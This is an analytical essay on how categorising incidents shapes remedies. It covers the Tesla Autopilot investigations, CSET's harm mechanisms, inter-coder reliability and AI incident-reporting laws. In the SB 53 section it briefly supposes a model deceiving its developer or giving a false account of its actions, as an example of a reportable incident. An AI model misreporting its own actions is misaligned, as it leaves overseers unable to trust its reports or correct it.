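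NHTSA did ask whether Tesla should have expected drivers to stop watching, because foreseeable misuse can count as a defect under US law. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", yet judged that Tesla had anticipated such misuse and dealt with any unreasonable risk. A recent update, for example, locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored its warnings. The agency also calculated that crash rates had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed its automatic steering, though this figure covers all driving, not just miles on Autopilot. It advised drivers to read their manuals and never wait for the car to brake, and added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

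In its later investigation, NHTSA instead asked whether Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent crashes due to lack of driver engagement". NHTSA (2024) reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a car that did so much of the driving, and that the mismatch had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 to improve the warnings and reduce confusion about whether Autopilot was on.

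In 2017 NHTSA treated inattention mainly as something for drivers to correct. By 2024 it treated the same behaviour as a consequence of the design, partly because it had far more crashes to study. The two agencies' 2017 conclusions make a better comparison, because both agencies studied the same crash, finished within eight months of each other, and largely agreed about what the car and its driver had done. But one was asking how to prevent the next crash, while the other was asking whether the product was defective.

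Wang and colleagues give the crash another label, "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", because the driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. That label would suggest a different remedy, such as checking whether a driver supervises the system less closely over months of use, which a warning that resets on every trip can't do.

### Why investigators find what they look for

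Accident researchers call this pattern "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". For the 2009 paper of that name, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual modelled accidents as a sequence of events that gets past weakened defences, much like the Swiss cheese model behind HFACS. The researchers argued that investigators find the kinds of cause their model includes, and that those causes then become the list of problems to fix. If a manual has headings for the operator, the equipment and the employer but none for the regulator, an investigator who follows it will probably recommend nothing to the regulator.

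This is good evidence of what organisations tell their investigators to look for, but weaker evidence of what investigators do, because the researchers compared documents rather than investigations of the same accident under different manuals.

The same three researchers next interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden for *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010). The investigators described many constraints that led them away from simply finding causes and fixing them. Most of these were organisational problems rather than errors of reasoning. In particular, many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which somebody already had a remedy.

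In such cases the available remedy influences the diagnosis. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best points to a remedy, which would deliberately bring the same influence into AI incident analysis. This is sensible for a team that has to fix something soon. But if coders never record causes that nobody can yet fix, their statistics won't show where new remedies are needed.

Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, tried to widen the choice of remedies with the Human Factors Intervention Matrix (HFIX). They describe it in *A Methodology for Assessing Safety Programs Targeting Human Error in Aviation* (2009). The matrix pairs each type of unsafe act in HFACS with five kinds of intervention, so that investigators consider more than the remedy they know best. They can then compare the options by cost, feasibility and likely effect.

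In the Williston crash, for example, an investigator could call the driver's failure a skill-based error if the driver simply stopped watching the road, or a decision error if he believed that Autopilot could handle crossing traffic. The entries below are invented.

| Kind of intervention | Skill-based error: he stopped watching | Decision error: he thought Autopilot could cope |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Require carmakers to monitor drivers' attention | Stop marketing that overstates the system |
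| People | Practise watching the road while the car steers | Teach drivers what the car can't detect |
| Technology | Add a camera that notices when the driver looks away | Show on the dashboard what the car can detect |
| Task | Leave some of the steering to the driver | Make the driver confirm the type of road before starting |
| Environment | Allow Autopilot only on roads without crossing traffic | Allow Autopilot only on roads without crossing traffic |

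Ergai's workshop graduates had trouble with both of these categories, so two investigators could easily choose different columns. Four of the five remedies would then differ. The fifth would have helped no matter which investigator was right, and it is close to one of the NTSB's recommendations. An organisation whose coders can't agree could reasonably start with remedies that help under either category.

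### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET gave the link between cause and remedy as a reason for its categories. In October 2025 it divided AI incidents into six "harm mechanisms", which it had drawn from more than 200 incidents and then tested on a random sample of 200. The first three involve someone who intends harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Bans on some uses, and strict oversight of military and police systems |
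| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes | Restricted access and limits on outputs |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker manipulates a system | Backup checks, so that no single input decides the outcome |
| AI failures | A system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output | Better testing, and a way for people to challenge decisions |
| Failures of human oversight | People who supervise a system don't catch or correct its errors | Interfaces that suit human attention and reaction times |
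| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone deployed it | Impact assessments before deployment |

CSET separates the mechanisms because a remedy for one may not fix another. Starbucks, for example, used an algorithm to schedule staff according to expected customer numbers. It saved money but gave employees unpredictable hours, often at short notice. More accurate predictions would not have prevented this integration harm, because the company had not set up the algorithm to keep hours stable.

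CSET allows an incident to have several mechanisms, and its report gives driver-assistance crashes as examples of both AI failures and failures of human oversight. Classifying a crash as an AI failure suggests improving detection and testing, while classifying it as an oversight failure suggests finding a better way to keep drivers involved. The Williston crash is an awkward fit for the AI-failure label, because CSET describes AI failures as generally unexpected and Tesla had not designed its car to recognise crossing traffic. A coder who counts every undetected truck as an error would still label it an AI failure.

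The categories can also be so broad that failures in the same one need different fixes. In Britain, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, yet human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled people's visas. In the United States, software called NarxCare scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors can overrule the score, but many are afraid to, because in some states the police can see their prescribing data without a warrant. CSET classifies both cases as failures of human oversight. Checking the reviewers' decisions for odd patterns might have improved them, but the doctors need legal protection.

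Even a precise label may not lead to an effective remedy. CSET cites research in which AI systems' explanations, which people expect to reduce overreliance, sometimes increased it. People who knew more about AI relied on it less, but some rejected good advice and made less accurate decisions.

Coders may also lack the evidence to choose between two mechanisms. In CSET's random sample, 48 of the 200 incidents could have been classified as either harm by design or misuse, because outsiders couldn't tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or abused an ordinary one. The distinction determines whether to act against the developer or the user.

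### Setting priorities by counting

Jiao and colleagues use category counts to decide what policymakers should do first. They want companion-style features switched off for minors, consent verification in systems that depict real people, and child-specific tests before anyone deploys AI in places such as schools. They base the consent proposal on 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, a third of their corpus. Coders attributed only 100 of these to malicious use, so Jiao and colleagues conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of them.

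That conclusion should hold despite the coders' main disagreements. Agreement on failure modes was only moderate, and one of the two least reliable distinctions was between contextual norms violation and governance noncompliance. Coders assigned 138 of the 447 incidents to the first and 78 to the second. If half of the 138 belonged under noncompliance, the totals would change to 69 and 147, but 216 incidents would still fall outside the misuse categories.

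The two weakest boundaries are both within broad families of failure modes. Contextual norms violation and noncompliance are both deployment failures, and improper and malicious use are both misuse. Confusing the categories in either pair doesn't change the family totals, so the total of 779 deployment failures is more reliable than the counts of 398 and 227 for categories within it. The families also indicate roughly who should act. For example, developers can address model failures, and platforms can control misuse.

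But family totals are less useful for deciding what to do. A regulator who learns that 59% of incidents were deployment failures still doesn't know whether to write new rules on age-appropriate design or enforce the existing ones.

Coders could also disagree about which family a failure belongs to. Pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of female classmates, and Jiao and colleagues coded this as malicious use. Across the corpus, however, coders more often attributed sexualisation and exploitation to contextual norms violation, which is in the deployment family. A second coder might reasonably have chosen that category here. Jiao and colleagues don't report how many disagreements crossed family lines.

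Their last two priorities are to divide duties between the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and to require companies to disclose incidents that involve children. They base both mainly on other research about governance, so recoding the incidents would make little difference to either.

Fine-grained categories can put the wrong problem first even when coders label most incidents correctly. Suppose that correct coding of 300 incidents would give 120 of overreliance, 100 of unpreparedness and 80 of inconsistency. If coders mislabel 30 of the overreliance incidents as unpreparedness and 10 of the unpreparedness incidents as overreliance, they will count 120 incidents of unpreparedness and only 100 of overreliance.

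| Category | Correct total | Moved out | Moved in | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 120 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Unpreparedness | 100 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Inconsistency | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The top two categories swap places, although the coders labelled 260 of the 300 incidents correctly. Their kappa against the correct labels is high:

Po = 260 / 300 = 0.867

Pe = (0.400 × 0.333) + (0.333 × 0.400) + (0.267 × 0.267) = 0.338

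κ = (0.867 − 0.338) / (1 − 0.338) = 0.80

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the coders had moved 20 incidents each way, they would have made the same 40 mistakes and reported the right totals. Each net move from overreliance to unpreparedness narrows the gap by two:

Gap = 20 − 2 × (net incidents moved)

Ten net moves produce a tie, and an eleventh reverses the order. Readers can't detect this from kappa, because it doesn't measure whether the coders' mistakes cancel out. Researchers would have to publish a table showing which categories the coders confused and in which direction.

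The cost of the swap depends on how an organisation spends its money. If it divides $300,000 in proportion to the counts, it will spend $20,000 on unpreparedness that should have gone to overreliance. If it funds only the biggest problem, it will spend all $300,000 on emergency drills when it should have redesigned the interface.

### When a category creates a legal duty

An organisation can usually decide what to do about a category of failure, but some laws remove that choice. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act gives providers 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

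Suppose an AI system shuts down part of a city's water supply and engineers restore it the next morning. If the provider considers the disruption irreversible, perhaps because the shutdown ruined equipment, it has two days to report the event. If the provider considers the disruption reversible and nobody was hurt, the event may fall into another category with a 15-day deadline, or it may not count as a serious incident.

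California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Most of these duties depend on the harm, so arguments about failure modes often won't affect them. A death must be reported within ten days whether it resulted from overreliance or unpreparedness. But the cause can determine whether anyone has to report. The AI Act covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", and a provider that blames the user entirely might argue that its system didn't lead to the harm in either way.

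SB 53 depends more explicitly on the cause, because parts of its definition describe what the model did. For example, a model's deception of its developer counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees a model give a false account of its actions could call this deception or an ordinary error, and only deception could trigger the duty.

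SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, in many cases until December 2027, so the deadlines may not yet bind most of the systems they were written for.

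### What else decides the remedy

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that taxonomies have little effect on safety, because publicity, cost and legal power determine which problems get fixed.

Before any categories are applied, publicity limits which incidents can be classified, because researchers can't code an incident that went unreported. CSET suspects that its sample underrepresents integration harms because they are less spectacular than misuse. Jiao and colleagues warn that their large count of sexualisation incidents doesn't mean that sexualisation does more damage than slower harms such as dependency.

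This reporting bias could be much larger than any coding error. Suppose journalists report one in ten overreliance incidents but only one in fifty that involve unpreparedness. The correct totals of 120 and 100 in the invented example would then represent 1,200 and 5,000 real incidents. Even coders who made no mistakes would rank overreliance first, although unpreparedness was more common.

Cost may explain part of Tesla's remedy. The company could deliver its recall as a software update, while fitting new hardware to about two million cars would have been slower and far more expensive. This looks like the habit the Swedish investigators described of settling on causes with a ready remedy, though it doesn't prove that Tesla reasoned that way. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026. That figure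 doesn't show whether the remedy worked, and NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 to assess whether it was adequate.

Legal power seems to have mattered even more. The board's 2017 recommendations were not binding, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. About eighteen months later, another Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car was travelling at 69 mph and that the driver had neither braked nor tried to steer away.

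Tesla recalled its cars only after an investigation by NHTSA, which could compel a recall. The company stated in its recall filing that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out the recall to resolve the investigation, so it changed the cars without agreeing on the diagnosis.

Still, NHTSA could use its legal power only because it had come to classify weak driver monitoring as a possible defect. If it had kept asking only whether Autopilot worked as designed, it would have had much less reason to seek a recall, however many crashes it reviewed.

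Nobody seems to have tested how classifying the same AI incidents differently changes what organisations fix. The evidence is mainly a few well-documented cases, a study of manuals and some interviews. The Autopilot investigations differed in their questions, their evidence and the agencies' powers, so nobody can say how much of the eventual remedy was due to the categories.
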